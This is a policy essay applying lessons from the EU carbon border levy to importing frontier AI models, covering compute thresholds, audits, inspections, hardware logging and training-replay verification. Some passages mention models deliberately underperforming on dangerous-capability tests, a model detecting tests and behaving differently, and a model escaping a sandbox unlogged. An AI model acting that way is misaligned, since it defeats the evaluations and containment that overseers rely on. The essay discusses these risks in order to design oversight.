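A company can reduce the carbon charge its European customers pay without cutting its emissions. Suppose it owns an electric furnace that emits 0.62 tonnes per tonne of steel and a blast furnace that emits 2.37, and each makes a million tonnes of steel a year. The company used to send half of each furnace's output to Europe, but now it sends all of the electric furnace's output there and sells the blast furnace's output elsewhere. The emissions embedded in its European exports fall by nearly 60%, but the two furnaces still emit a total of 2.99 million tonnes a year.

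Trade specialists call this resource shuffling. CBAM has a rule against it within a single factory. If an operator makes the same product by two methods on one site, it must use the average emissions of both, so it cannot claim that all its exports came from the cleaner furnace. The rule does not apply across separate factories, so large companies with several sites can still do a lot of shuffling.

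The Council and the Parliament reached a provisional deal on 1 December 2026 that would give the Commission more power to act against harmful shuffling, as Silva (2026) reports in *European Council, Parliament provisionally agree CBAM downstream extension*. Officials would find it difficult to distinguish abuse from an expected response to the charge, such as a company sending its cleanest steel to the customers who pay most for it.

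An AI developer could do something similar by selling the EU a model trained under strict safeguards while training riskier ones in the same laboratory. Duties covering all of a developer's advanced models would guard against this, much as the averaging rule does within one factory.

### Processed goods

CBAM currently covers steel but not most products made from it. A foreign manufacturer can make steel into a machine part and export the part to the EU without paying the charge. European manufacturers of the same part have to buy steel whose price includes a carbon cost, so they may lose business. The charge can then move leakage further along the supply chain instead of preventing it.

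The December deal would extend CBAM to 417 processed goods from January 2028. EUbusiness' *EU strikes deal to revise EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026) gives three criteria for choosing them. Carbon costs must make up at least 5% of the product's total cost, imports must supply at least 10% of the EU market, and making the product must release at least 150,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The annual value of imports covered by CBAM would rise from €111 billion to €265 billion.

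The list grew during the negotiations. The Commission proposed about 180 products in December 2025, and the Parliament then asked for 457, according to Silva's *EU widens CBAM to 417 downstream goods, retains safeguard clause* (2026). Both institutions still have to adopt the deal formally.

Each step along the supply chain makes the data harder to collect. The maker of a tractor part may need emissions figures from its supplier's supplier. Associations of car, car-part and farm-machinery makers warned before the deal that companies without such data would have to use default values, which might overstate their emissions. The associations have an interest in avoiding the charge, but their point about data is fair. The mark-ups encourage a factory to measure its own emissions, but a manufacturer several steps away may be unable to make it do so.

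The deal also allows exceptions. Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026) describes a process for temporarily exempting goods in "serious and unforeseen circumstances" that would harm the EU's internal market. A separate brake covers price shocks. One specialist told Silva that import prices would have to stay 62% above their five-year average for six months before the EU could use this brake, and that it could do so for at most one year in ten.

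### Credit for carbon prices paid abroad

A foreign government could try to spare its exporters the charge by setting a carbon price and then refunding it. To address this, the Commission's November regulation counts only what the producer actually paid, after free permits, refunds and other compensation.

Suppose a steelworks faces a carbon price of €10 a tonne but gets free permits for 90% of its emissions, so it pays an average of €1 a tonne. For steel with embedded emissions of 2.37 tonnes, its European customer can deduct €2.37 from the border charge, rather than €23.70. This matters a great deal in China because the EU now recognises the country's national carbon market but gives no credit for free permits, according to Caixin's *中国碳市场获欧盟“碳关税”认可 但免费配额不计入抵扣* (2026).

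The harder cases involve money that a government returns for a good purpose. Under the Commission's May 2026 draft, companies would not have to subtract grants they received from a carbon pricing scheme to cut their own emissions, provided that every installation could apply, the grants were not automatic and the decisions were public. Riddell and Bonnet list these conditions, which would exclude a simple refund. Officials would still have to judge whether a foreign subsidy programme really served its stated aim, using documents written by the foreign government and the companies it supports.

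## Turning duties about training into evidence about a model

Under CBAM, an importer reports one figure, the emissions released in making each tonne of a product. Training-stage requirements have no such figure, so the legislator must decide for each duty what evidence will count. A duty to "train models safely" doesn't specify any evidence that a foreign developer could send to an official. Compliance is much easier to prove when the duty is to test the model for help with biological weapons each time the computing power used in training doubles, and to keep the dated results.

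*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to license advanced models, uses American aviation rules as a guide. One rule requires a plane's emergency lights to work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. The proposal argues that AI requirements should be just as specific and testable by experiment, and should together cover all the important risks. It also warns that very specific requirements can create an illusion of safety when they leave something out.

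The evidence must also concern the version that residents use. A law can require the developer to identify that version with a hash, a short code calculated from the model's parameter file. Altering the file changes the hash. Officials can recalculate the hash of an open-weight model, but if they only have remote access to a model, they can't easily tell which version they are using.

### Three groups of duties

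Testers can check the finished model for the effects of some duties, such as removing instructions for making pathogens from the training data or training the model to refuse requests for help with chemical weapons. A border measure can require access to the model and test results that officials can reproduce. A good result doesn't prove that the developer used the required method, but this may not matter if the legislator mainly cares about what the model can do. A bigger problem is that a developer could cheat by training a model to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) calls making evaluations robust to this "a very difficult open problem".

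Other duties leave records. A developer that must report its computing power will have logs and bills, and one that must evaluate a model during training will have dated results. A border measure can require both, along with the sources of the training data. Officials can check whether the figures are plausible. For example, 30,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second will perform about 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 125 days. If the developer declares a tenth of that total but its cloud bill covers all those chips for the whole period, it would need to explain the difference.

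The remaining duties concern only the developer's conduct, such as guarding the parameters, containing tests and stopping training when the model reaches a risk limit. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes a House bill with another such duty, which would make leading developers build the capacity to shut down their models. A border measure can require a description of the arrangements, an outside inspector's report and a signed statement that carries penalties if it is false, but these cannot show what happened on every day of training.

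Compliance with the duty to stop training when a model reaches a set limit is the hardest to prove. A developer whose model never reached the limit will have no record of stopping, and one that trained past the limit has good reason to hide it. The law can at least require developers to file their limits with the regulator before training starts, so that they can't choose a convenient limit afterwards.

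### A ban, a certificate, disclosure or a charge

| Measure | What the developer must do | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban without approval | Wait for officials to approve the model | Officials can keep out a dangerous model | It needs many skilled officials and delays safe models too |
| Certificate | Have an approved outsider confirm compliance | The outsider can work abroad at the developer's invitation | The developer usually chooses and pays the outsider |
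| Disclosure duty | File or publish the evidence | It is cheap and quick | Nobody has to judge whether the evidence is good enough |
| Charge | Pay according to a measure of risk | The developer can choose the cheapest way to reduce its bill | A dangerous model can enter if its developer pays |

State laws in California, New York and Illinois centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Proposals in Congress go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verification organisations, which is closer to certification than to approval. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a release.

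The US government already approves some releases informally. According to the Center for American Progress, a think tank, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request, then launched it widely in July 2026 after officials agreed.

An approval rule can work only as well as the office that runs it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a framework in which the government's testing centre must evaluate models before release but cannot block them. Developers could release a model anyway if the centre missed its deadline, so an understaffed centre would have little effect.

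Certificates suit imported models best, because the developer can invite a verifier in, as factories do under the EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM). A state could reasonably ask every developer above a threshold for disclosure and a certificate, and require approval only when the evidence suggests a dangerous ability.

### Why a price suits carbon better than safety

A carbon price works because tonnes of emissions are interchangeable. If one steelworks pays to keep emitting and another cuts its emissions by the same amount, the climate is no worse off. Good security at one AI laboratory doesn't offset poor security at another. If thieves steal a dangerous model from a careless laboratory, excellent security elsewhere doesn't reduce the damage.

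The harm also builds up differently. One more tonne of carbon dioxide does very little damage, so a regulator can set the price slightly too low and correct it the next year. A model that helped somebody make a biological weapon could do enormous harm at once, even if its developer had paid the full charge. The developer in the earlier example made $2 billion a year in the regulating state, so it could pay several hundred million dollars without changing anything.

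Developers also disagree about how dangerous their models are. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites work by Guerreiro and colleagues showing that taxes fall short when they do. A tax on computing power, for instance, costs worried and complacent developers the same, but the complacent ones will probably still test less.

Liability is a better financial incentive because it applies to the harm itself. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. But a court may be unable to collect from a foreign developer, and no developer could pay for a large enough catastrophe.

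### Tradable computing permits

In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026), Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard's Carr-Ryan Center, tries to overcome the lack of a unit by pricing computing power and adjusting for risk. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes and cap the total computing power available for them. Developers would need tradable permits for each run. Independent evaluators would set a multiplier for each developer, so one with strong safeguards would need fewer permits. Random audits and rising penalties would deter cheating.

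Suppose a run uses 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and each permit covers 10<sup>24</sup> operations and costs $1 million (these figures are invented). A careful developer with a multiplier of 0.8 would need 160 permits, costing $160 million, while a careless one with a multiplier of 1.5 would need 300, costing $300 million. Good safeguards would therefore save $140 million. The duties in the earlier worked example cost $200 million per model, so a developer would save money by skipping them and buying the extra permits. A regulator could raise the permit price or widen the gap between multipliers, but would have to guess by how much.

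Christoph argues that computing power is easier to regulate than ability because companies already meter it and regulators can verify it. That is true of computing power, but the multiplier depends on the difficult judgements about safeguards and misuse that the proposal was meant to avoid. There is also no obvious safe total on which to base the cap. Christoph concedes that "compute is not harm", that developers might split runs to stay below the threshold, and that governments could use the monitoring for surveillance.

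Models trained abroad would add another problem, because the state would have to demand permits when they entered the market and verify the computing power and safeguards used abroad. Once officials had verified both, they would have the evidence needed for a certificate and could refuse any model with poor safeguards.

In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), Larsen and colleagues instead propose capping the production of AI hardware and robots and auctioning permits before companies build them. This is harder to evade, but it depends on countries agreeing on a cap, so it offers little to a state acting alone.

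### Licensing before training

*Certified Safe* dates from 2024, when no model had yet crossed its threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Under its licensing scheme, a developer would apply before training with a description of the model and its data, a training timetable, predictions of the model's abilities at several checkpoints, and plans for safety and security. Training could begin only after the regulator had checked these and approved the data centres.

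During training, the developer would test the model at each checkpoint and compare the results with its predictions. If the model were much more capable than expected, the developer would have to strengthen its protections, and the regulator could order a pause. Meanwhile, the developer and the regulator would agree on the requirements for release and the experiments to test them. A model that passed would get a licence stating where and how the developer could offer it.

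The proposal describes several of its own problems. Developers might falsify results or use a model secretly inside the company. Nobody knows how to write a complete list of requirements or design a reliable experiment for each one. The process might also be too expensive for small companies and slow down American innovation. The comparison with aviation is limited because engineers understand planes far better than anyone understands these models, and because a model, unlike a plane, might detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

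An importing state could not copy the scheme directly, because a foreign developer might finish training before it decides to sell there, and no regulator can authorise training that has already happened. Requiring prior authorisation would exclude such models even if the developer had trained them carefully. The state could instead accept predictions that the developer had filed with a trusted outsider before training. A state that controls the supply of chips could also give the newest ones only to developers that accept oversight, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests.

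### Presuming the worst about undocumented models

The EU's carbon border levy (CBAM) charges importers more when they lack verified emissions data. An AI law could similarly presume that a developer took no safeguards unless it shows otherwise. The closest precedent is the EU AI Act's presumption that models above its computing threshold have systemic risk. *Beyond FLOPs*, by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, notes that the developer can argue that its model doesn't present such risks. But that presumption depends on knowing how much computing power was used in training, so a default for undocumented models would have to apply when that figure is missing.

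The regulator should apply a separate presumption for each duty, so that one lost file doesn't lead it to reject the whole model. If the developer can't document how much computing power it used, the regulator would treat the model as above the threshold. If the developer can't show that it removed dangerous material, the regulator would assume that the model had learned it. The developer would then have to pay for independent tests and, until they were finished, offer the model only through remote access with filters and monitoring. If evaluations from training are missing, the model would need a full evaluation before release and a gradual launch.

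The developer's conduct is harder to deal with. If nobody can show that the developer guarded the parameters, the regulator might presume that thieves have a copy, but no filter on the official version would make the stolen one safer. The regulator could demand an inspection within a few months as a condition of continued sales, or refuse the model. Either step would protect future models better than the one already trained.

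A default that assumes no safeguards should push many developers to disclose. The most careful have the most to gain, so they would probably produce evidence first. Customers and officials would then become more suspicious of the rest, which would give the next most careful a reason to follow. Unlike CBAM's default values, this default does not favour the worst performers. However, a developer hiding something worse than missing safeguards, such as a theft, would still prefer not to disclose.

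Requiring evidence about a model's training works only if developers can still produce it. If lawmakers announce the required records a year ahead, developers have time to keep them. Applying the law to models already trained mostly punishes developers for not keeping records that nobody had required. Developers also need to trust the regulator with trade secrets, and the market must be valuable enough to justify the effort of complying.

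Small developers could be shut out even if their models are safe. Suppose the evidence costs $2 million to prepare and the default duties cost $5 million. A developer that earns $2 billion a year in the state will provide the evidence, but one that earns $1 million will leave, however careful it was. An open-weight model whose developers no longer support it may have nobody to provide the evidence.

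*Certified Safe* mentions subsidies for smaller organisations. Exempting these organisations is simpler. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), since revised, required yearly outside audits only of developers that, over three years, had revenue above $50 million and had spent at least $1 billion on AI development. But a small company can release a dangerous model, so it is safer to exempt clearly weak models and to give small developers of strong models free tests and a shorter form.

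### Which models should the rule cover?

The usual threshold is the computing power used to train a model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives good reasons for this measure, namely that developers can estimate it before training, there are accepted ways to measure it, and data centre operators may be able to confirm it. But the report advises against using it alone, partly because better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends it as a first filter that leads to notification and closer study. An importing state could use it to decide who must file a declaration, but shouldn't use it to decide what safeguards the model needs.

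A threshold that counts only pre-training is especially weak. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations for pre-training and 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> for reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. The total is 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup>, but the model would fall below a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> that counted only pre-training. The July text of the FRONTIER Act avoided this by counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning too. But it let officials raise the threshold and not lower it, so they could not have responded if smaller runs became dangerous.

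Even a complete count of the computing power used in training leaves out what a model uses to answer questions. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, could gain abilities that a threshold based on training would miss. Such a threshold can also miss specialised models. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn note that a US Treasury rule on investment in Chinese AI sets a limit of 10<sup>25</sup> operations for most systems but 10<sup>24</sup> for those trained mainly on biological sequences. They also worry that developers might stop training just below a threshold and release a less reliable model.

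One alternative is to compare models with one another. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. This threshold rises as models improve, but a model that can help make a weapon remains dangerous after newer ones overtake it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes regulating large developers as companies instead, partly because a system's abilities also depend on the software around the model. That approach suits duties about laboratories, such as protecting model parameters, but misses a small company that builds on someone else's model.

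### Models built from other models

A company can fine-tune an open-weight model with a tiny fraction of the computation used to train it, or train a student model on a stronger model's answers. If the rule counts only the new computation, both may fall far below the threshold. If a student uses 10<sup>24</sup> operations and its teacher used 3 × 10<sup>26</sup>, the student's own total is weak evidence of what it can do.

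Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* propose counting every computation that affected a model's output. For a distilled model, that would include the training of its teacher, the model it learned from. This treats the distilled model more sensibly, but its developer may not know how much computation the teacher's training used, and a rival that trained the teacher has no reason to disclose it. New York's RAISE Act, in the version that Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe, takes the simpler approach of covering models distilled from a model that used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and over $100 million of computing power.

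The law should therefore require developers to disclose which models a model was derived from, as well as the computing power used to train it. A company that fine-tunes a model could reuse the original developer's records of data and computing power, but it would have to repeat any tests of behaviour, because even light fine-tuning can remove a refusal. In distillation, the student model's developer has the teacher model's answers used for training and can hand them over for inspection, even if the teacher's developer refuses to help. If the student's developer won't say where those answers came from, the regulator could presume that the teacher was above the threshold.

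### A sample declaration

Northfield, a fictional Canadian developer, wants to offer its model Aspen 2 by remote access in a state with a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It might declare the following.

| Line | Declaration and evidence | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identity | Aspen 2, version 2.1, with the hash of its parameter file | Whether residents always get this version |
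| 2. Computing power | 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in pre-training and 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> afterwards; cloud bills attached | Whether Northfield also used another provider |
| 3. Ancestry | Trained partly on 600,000 answers from Aspen 1; copies attached | Whether text from the internet included other models' answers |
| 4. Training data | List of sources; filter removed 40,000 documents about pathogens; filter code and test results attached | Whether the filter missed documents, or the model can work out what they contained |
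| 5. Refusals | Refused 1,970 of 2,000 requests about chemical weapons; regulator can repeat the test | How it responds to unfamiliar tricks, or when it doesn't suspect a test |
| 6. Evaluations during training | Results from four checkpoints; an outside evaluator signed the last two | Whether the first two are genuine, and whether testers found the model's full abilities |
| 7. Guarding parameters | Inspector's report on the data centre, dated March | Whether anyone copied the parameters before or after the visit |
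| 8. Containing tests | Design of the sandbox and a log showing one blocked attempt to reach the internet | Whether the model got out without leaving an entry in the log |
| 9. Stopping | Risk limit filed before training; model stayed below it in all four evaluations | Whether Northfield would have stopped if the model had passed the limit |
| 10. Other models | One stronger unreleased model, under the same security rules | What that model can do, and whether there are others |

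The regulator could accept the cloud bills on line 2 and repeat the refusal test on line 5 within days. Under the default presumption, it would treat the two unsigned evaluations on line 6 as missing and order a full evaluation before a general launch. For lines 7 to 10, it would have to decide how much to trust Northfield and its inspector.

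## Checking what a developer did abroad

After Northfield's declaration, the regulator still had to decide how far to trust the company about its security, its test environments and its other models. It could accept a signature, or go as far as demanding a mathematical proof that a particular training run produced the model. More intrusive methods don't always give better evidence, since a worried engineer might reveal a theft that no proof about training could detect.

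### Signed statements and documents

A signed statement is the easiest evidence to obtain, and it can cover compliance with any duty, or even whether the company has a stronger model in reserve. It identifies someone who is responsible if the claim is false, though it doesn't show that the claim is true. California's SB 53 already prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and the European Commission can already fine providers for misleading information. A signatory abroad with no local assets has less to fear from penalties, so the law should also make continued sales depend on the statement being true.

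Documents are harder to fake because a dishonest developer has to keep many of them consistent, and records kept by someone else are better still. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates the readiness of 20 methods of monitoring and control, and considers cloud companies' billing and usage records ready to use today. These records don't cover a developer's own data centres, however, and a customer can split its work among several providers. Ansari also points out that rules in the EU, the United States and the UK have all relied on developers to report their own computing power, without independent technical checks.

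Officials who receive a log after training can't easily tell whether it was written during training or afterward. To address this, the developer could send the regulator a hash of its logs every week during training. The hashes would reveal nothing about the contents, but officials could later use them to detect changes to the logs, though not entries that were false when written.

### Tests of the finished model

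Regulators can already test a foreign developer's model remotely, subject to the weaknesses described above. They also need to know that the developer didn't prepare a special version for them. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to test a model without seeing its parameters. The regulator chooses the kind of test, and the developer sends a cryptographic fingerprint that commits it to one set of parameters. The regulator chooses the questions only after receiving the fingerprint, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit them. The developer then runs the test and returns the score, with a mathematical proof that the committed model achieved it.

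For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a text of 512 tokens (a few hundred words), and checking the proof took less than half a second. The leading models are much larger, so this is still a research method. The proof also doesn't show how the developer trained the model or that residents are using that model.

### Independent auditors

An auditor can examine records that a developer would never send to a foreign government. CBAM's accredited verifiers do this in factories, at the operator's invitation. In an AI laboratory, an auditor might ask for the access logs from thirty randomly chosen dates, or check that the company ran the evaluations it reported. These checks give good evidence about records and routine procedures but weaker evidence about days the auditor didn't sample, and an auditor could miss a whole project that the company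 kept hidden.

Accounting firms already audit cloud companies' security in roughly this way. Audits of AI safety practices are less developed. *Frontier AI Auditing* sets out four levels of assurance. At the highest, auditors would arrive at short notice, test samples of hardware and monitor continuously for deception. Ansari notes that the proposal describes this level as not yet feasible. Outside evaluators already test some models, but checking whether a company followed its own rules is a different job.

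The developer usually chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports a failure may lose next year's fee. Few people understand how advanced models are trained, and many of them have worked for the leading developers or hope to. A regulator could assign auditors from an approved list, pay them from a fund that all developers contribute to, and stop them from selling advice to the companies they audit. It could also have a different auditor repeat a few audits. The regulator can withdraw approval from an auditor based abroad but may be unable to punish it.

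Auditors would also learn trade secrets that a rival would pay a great deal for. The safest arrangement is for them to read the material in a locked room at the laboratory, on a computer with no outside connection, and take away only their conclusions. Keeping the material there matters most for the model's parameters, because if a regulator demanded a copy to check the developer's security, that copy could also be stolen.

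### Reports from staff

Employees may know about conduct that leaves no record, such as a manager's decision to continue training past a risk limit. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent ways to check compliance, three of which rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. They consider whistleblower programmes relatively ready because they need no new technology. How well these programmes work depends on how many people took part in the violation and how loyal those people are. Many employees would have to stay silent to hide a large training run, but one person may be able to copy parameters onto a laptop without anyone else knowing.

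A lack of reports from staff proves little, since they may be unaware of violations or afraid to report them. SB 53 protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger, and it requires the largest developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. Employees in other countries are harder to protect. Their employer may fire them or their own government may prosecute them for disclosing secrets, and the regulating state may be unable to prevent either. It can offer them anonymity and a reward, and it can require developers, as a condition of sale, to release staff from confidentiality agreements that would prevent them from reporting safety violations.

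### Inspection on site

An inspector can check whether a data centre's doors lock, choose which machines to examine and ask an engineer to demonstrate how the sandbox blocks a connection. Ansari considers physical inspection ready to use. Its main limits are labour and time. An inspector who finds good security in June learns little about the site's security in March, and can't tell what chips are computing by looking at them.

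The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long inspected factories abroad. As of March 2021, 73% of the factories registered to make active ingredients for the US market were in other countries, as were 52% of those making finished drugs, according to DCAT Value Chain Insights' *FDA & Foreign Mfg Inspections*.

The FDA can't force a factory in India to accept an inspection, but it can act against the drugs the factory ships to the US. Under the Food and Drug Administration Safety and Innovation Act of 2012, a drug counts as adulterated if its factory delays, limits or refuses an inspection. The FDA can then put the factory on an import alert, which lets officials detain its shipments without examining them. A factory that refuses will probably lose its American customers. An AI law could similarly treat a model as non-compliant if its developer refused an inspection.

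The same Act changed how often inspectors went abroad. Before it, US law required inspections of domestic factories every two years but set no schedule for foreign ones (Claims Journal, 2019). The FDA inspected 11% of foreign drug factories in 2010, a rate of about one inspection per factory every nine years, and 21% in 2016, a rate of about one every five years.

The FDA struggled to sustain even these foreign inspections. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in *Drug Safety* (2024) that foreign inspections peaked in fiscal year 2016 and that the FDA postponed most of them in March 2020 because of the pandemic, creating a backlog. The FDA did 56% fewer inspections at home and abroad in fiscal year 2020 than in each of the previous two years, according to GAO figures in ECA Academy's *GAO criticizes FDA's current Inspections Approach*.

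During the pandemic, the FDA relied partly on inspection reports from foreign regulators it trusted and partly on records it requested from factories. GAO found that the FDA kept using the foreign reports afterwards but planned to limit remote record reviews to narrower purposes. This suggests the FDA considers another regulator's visit a better substitute for its own inspection than a review of records. GAO also found that investigators had generally been leaving faster than the FDA could hire them.

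The FDA almost never warns domestic drug factories of an inspection, but it may give foreign ones up to 12 weeks' notice, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Official Highlights Foreign Drug Manufacturing Oversight Challenges Faced by FDA*. This gives foreign factories time to fix or hide problems. By May 2024 the FDA was piloting unannounced foreign visits and the use of independent interpreters, and a year later it said it would make more of the unannounced visits.

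AI regulators would have far fewer sites to cover than drug regulators. The EU's AI Office sent its first requests for information to just over 30 companies, and a small team could visit that many every year. But a drug factory repeats the same process for years, so one visit provides evidence about many batches, whereas an AI developer could finish a training run during 12 weeks' notice of an inspection and use different methods for the next. Inspectors would need to know when a run starts and visit while it is under way. Few countries have an AI inspectorate with legal powers to enter laboratories, so a regulator would also have few foreign inspection reports to rely on.

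### Laws that block inspectors and records

A developer's invitation may not be enough for an official visit, because foreign officials also need the host state's consent. Swiss law, for example, makes it a crime to carry out official acts for a foreign state on Swiss soil without permission. A private auditor hired by the developer usually avoids this problem, though perhaps not if acting on a foreign regulator's orders.

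Records can be just as difficult to obtain. China's Data Security Law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. A developer that works for its country's armed forces may hold classified material that it cannot share. Export controls may cover technical information about chips, and privacy law may restrict access to training data or users' conversations.

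A dispute over financial audits shows that these obstacles can be overcome. For years China kept American inspectors from examining the work of Chinese firms that audited companies listed in the United States. In 2020 Congress passed a law to remove those companies from American exchanges if inspectors were still denied access. The two governments reached an agreement in 2022, and the inspectors examined the audit papers in Hong Kong. But China had a great deal to lose, and a small country threatening to exclude an AI model would have less influence.

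The regulator should ask developers early which records they cannot legally hand over and what they can provide instead, such as a report from an auditor in their own country. Otherwise, an honest developer could have to choose between breaking its country's law and losing access to the market. Because some developers could use a secrecy law as an excuse, the regulator should still apply the legal consequences for missing evidence.

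### Records from data centres and chips

Inspectors would learn more from a data centre if the chips recorded their own activity. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed an early scheme for checking large training runs in this way:

1. Software built into each chip copies the part of the model in its memory at random moments. It stores a hash of this snapshot where the owner can't alter it, and the owner keeps the snapshot.
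2. The developer keeps a transcript of the training, including the data, the settings and saved versions of the model.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, look for tampering and read the hashes. The owner can send the chips to a neutral site if it doesn't want inspectors in its data centre.
4. The developer produces the transcript that matches each hash. The two sides then repeat short pieces of the training on computers they both trust. If the results match, inspectors can use the transcript to check the data and computing power against the rules.
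5. Governments track advanced chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody can secretly collect enough for a large run.

Assuming ten million chips worldwide, Shavit estimated that inspectors would need to make about 232,000 chip checks a year to have a 90% chance of catching a training run of about 10<sup>25</sup> operations within a month of its end. If each inspector made 1,000 checks a year, this would take 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had about 280 inspectors in 2021.

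The scheme has large gaps. Many chips already in use lack the necessary security features, and the software can't easily distinguish AI training from work such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt. In April 2026, Ansari described this kind of verification as still in the research stage. Ansari cites estimates that chips that reliably count their own operations would take another 18 months to four years to develop, and four more years to come into wide use.

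More recent designs are meant to work with existing chips. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes devices called network taps that record the data passing between computers. The developer commits to these records, and inspectors choose pieces at random to recheck in a facility with no outside connection. Baker and colleagues also suggest measuring a data centre's electricity use to check for undeclared work. They expect developers could get round both kinds of device until engineers have done much more building and testing.

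Some chips can already sign a statement about the software they are running, using a secret key built in during manufacture. This method is fast, but the regulator has to trust the manufacturer. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that existing hardware is enough to verify compliance with some agreements. But those designs assume that governments have agreed to cooperate. A state acting alone would have to persuade each developer to install the equipment.

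### Repeating part of the training

The fourth step of Shavit's scheme depends on being able to recognise a false transcript. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, developed tests for this. They used the fact that a model temporarily remembers text it has just trained on. For any piece of text, they calculated:

**memorisation = average error on unseen text − error on this text**

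Suppose a model's error on unseen text stays at 3.0, while its error on a certain article falls from 3.0 in one saved version to 2.7 in the next. Memorisation, the gap between the two errors, has risen from 0 to 0.3, which suggests that the developer trained the model on the article between those versions. If the articles that the transcript lists for that period show no such rise, the transcript is probably false.

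A dishonest developer might instead invent a different set of data that leads to the same final model. To make this harder, Choi and colleagues had the developer commit in advance to the random numbers that set the model's starting parameters and the order of the data. The checker could also repeat a few suspicious stretches of training. The tests added as little as 1.3% to the computing power used in training. But the checker had to see the data and the parameters, and small changes to the data could go undetected.

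The memorisation test also has trouble detecting undeclared data. It can show that a model trained on the declared articles, but not that it trained only on those. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, confirmed this weakness and proposed a signed log instead. At every update, their system records a fingerprint of the data and of the parameters before and after. It also repeats a random 1% of updates to check that the recorded data produced the recorded change. Outsiders can check the log with little effort.

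In Liu and Sharma's experiments, the system almost always detected data changes large enough to corrupt a model. On a model with two billion parameters, it increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%, which is low enough to be practical. But the checking program runs on the developer's own computers, and they assume that the developer can't forge the program's behaviour. That is a big assumption to make about a well-funded company with a strong reason to cheat.

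Rounding also makes it harder to check a developer's training by repeating it. If a computer keeps only three digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Chips add numbers in different orders, so an honest repeat of the training can give a slightly different result. The checker has to allow for such differences, and a dishonest developer can hide a change within that allowance.

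In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) removed this room for error by fixing the order of every calculation. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters and published all its data, code and hashes, along with a saved version from every hundredth step. Anyone can repeat a step on an ordinary computer and get exactly the same result. Training cost about five times as much as usual, and few commercial developers would publish so much.

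Much of that expense comes from getting different types of chip to produce the same results. An auditor who uses the same type as the developer can reproduce the developer's results exactly at less expense. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) exactly repeated 2,100 fine-tuning steps on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. In their system, the developer seals its records before the auditor chooses which steps to repeat.

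If a run has N steps, k of them false, and the auditor checks s at random, the chance of catching at least one is:

**1 − C(N − k, s) ÷ C(N, s)**

An auditor who checks 10 of 200 training steps at random has a 5% chance of catching a single false step, and a 41% chance of catching at least one if ten are false. To reach 90%, the auditor would have to check about 40 steps if ten were false, but 180 if only one was. Random checks are therefore much more likely to catch a developer that left out a safety filter throughout training than one that added a little forbidden data.

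Xia and colleagues tried to improve the odds by concentrating checks on training steps with unusual records. This cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests where the developer had changed a training setting. In another test, where the developer had skipped some updates, the records looked normal and the audit took 38% longer than random checking.

Repeating a developer's work to check it exposes the developer's methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests doing this in a data centre that both sides trust and releasing only the verdict. It still warns that the code involved could become some of the most sensitive information a government has.

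### Proofs that keep the model secret

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a calculation is correct without revealing the private information in it. The developer first commits to its data and parameters. It then turns the training calculation into a very large set of equations and proves that it knows numbers that satisfy them all. Anyone can check the proof in seconds without seeing the data or the model. However, *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that such proofs usually reveal the training procedure, which is often a trade secret.

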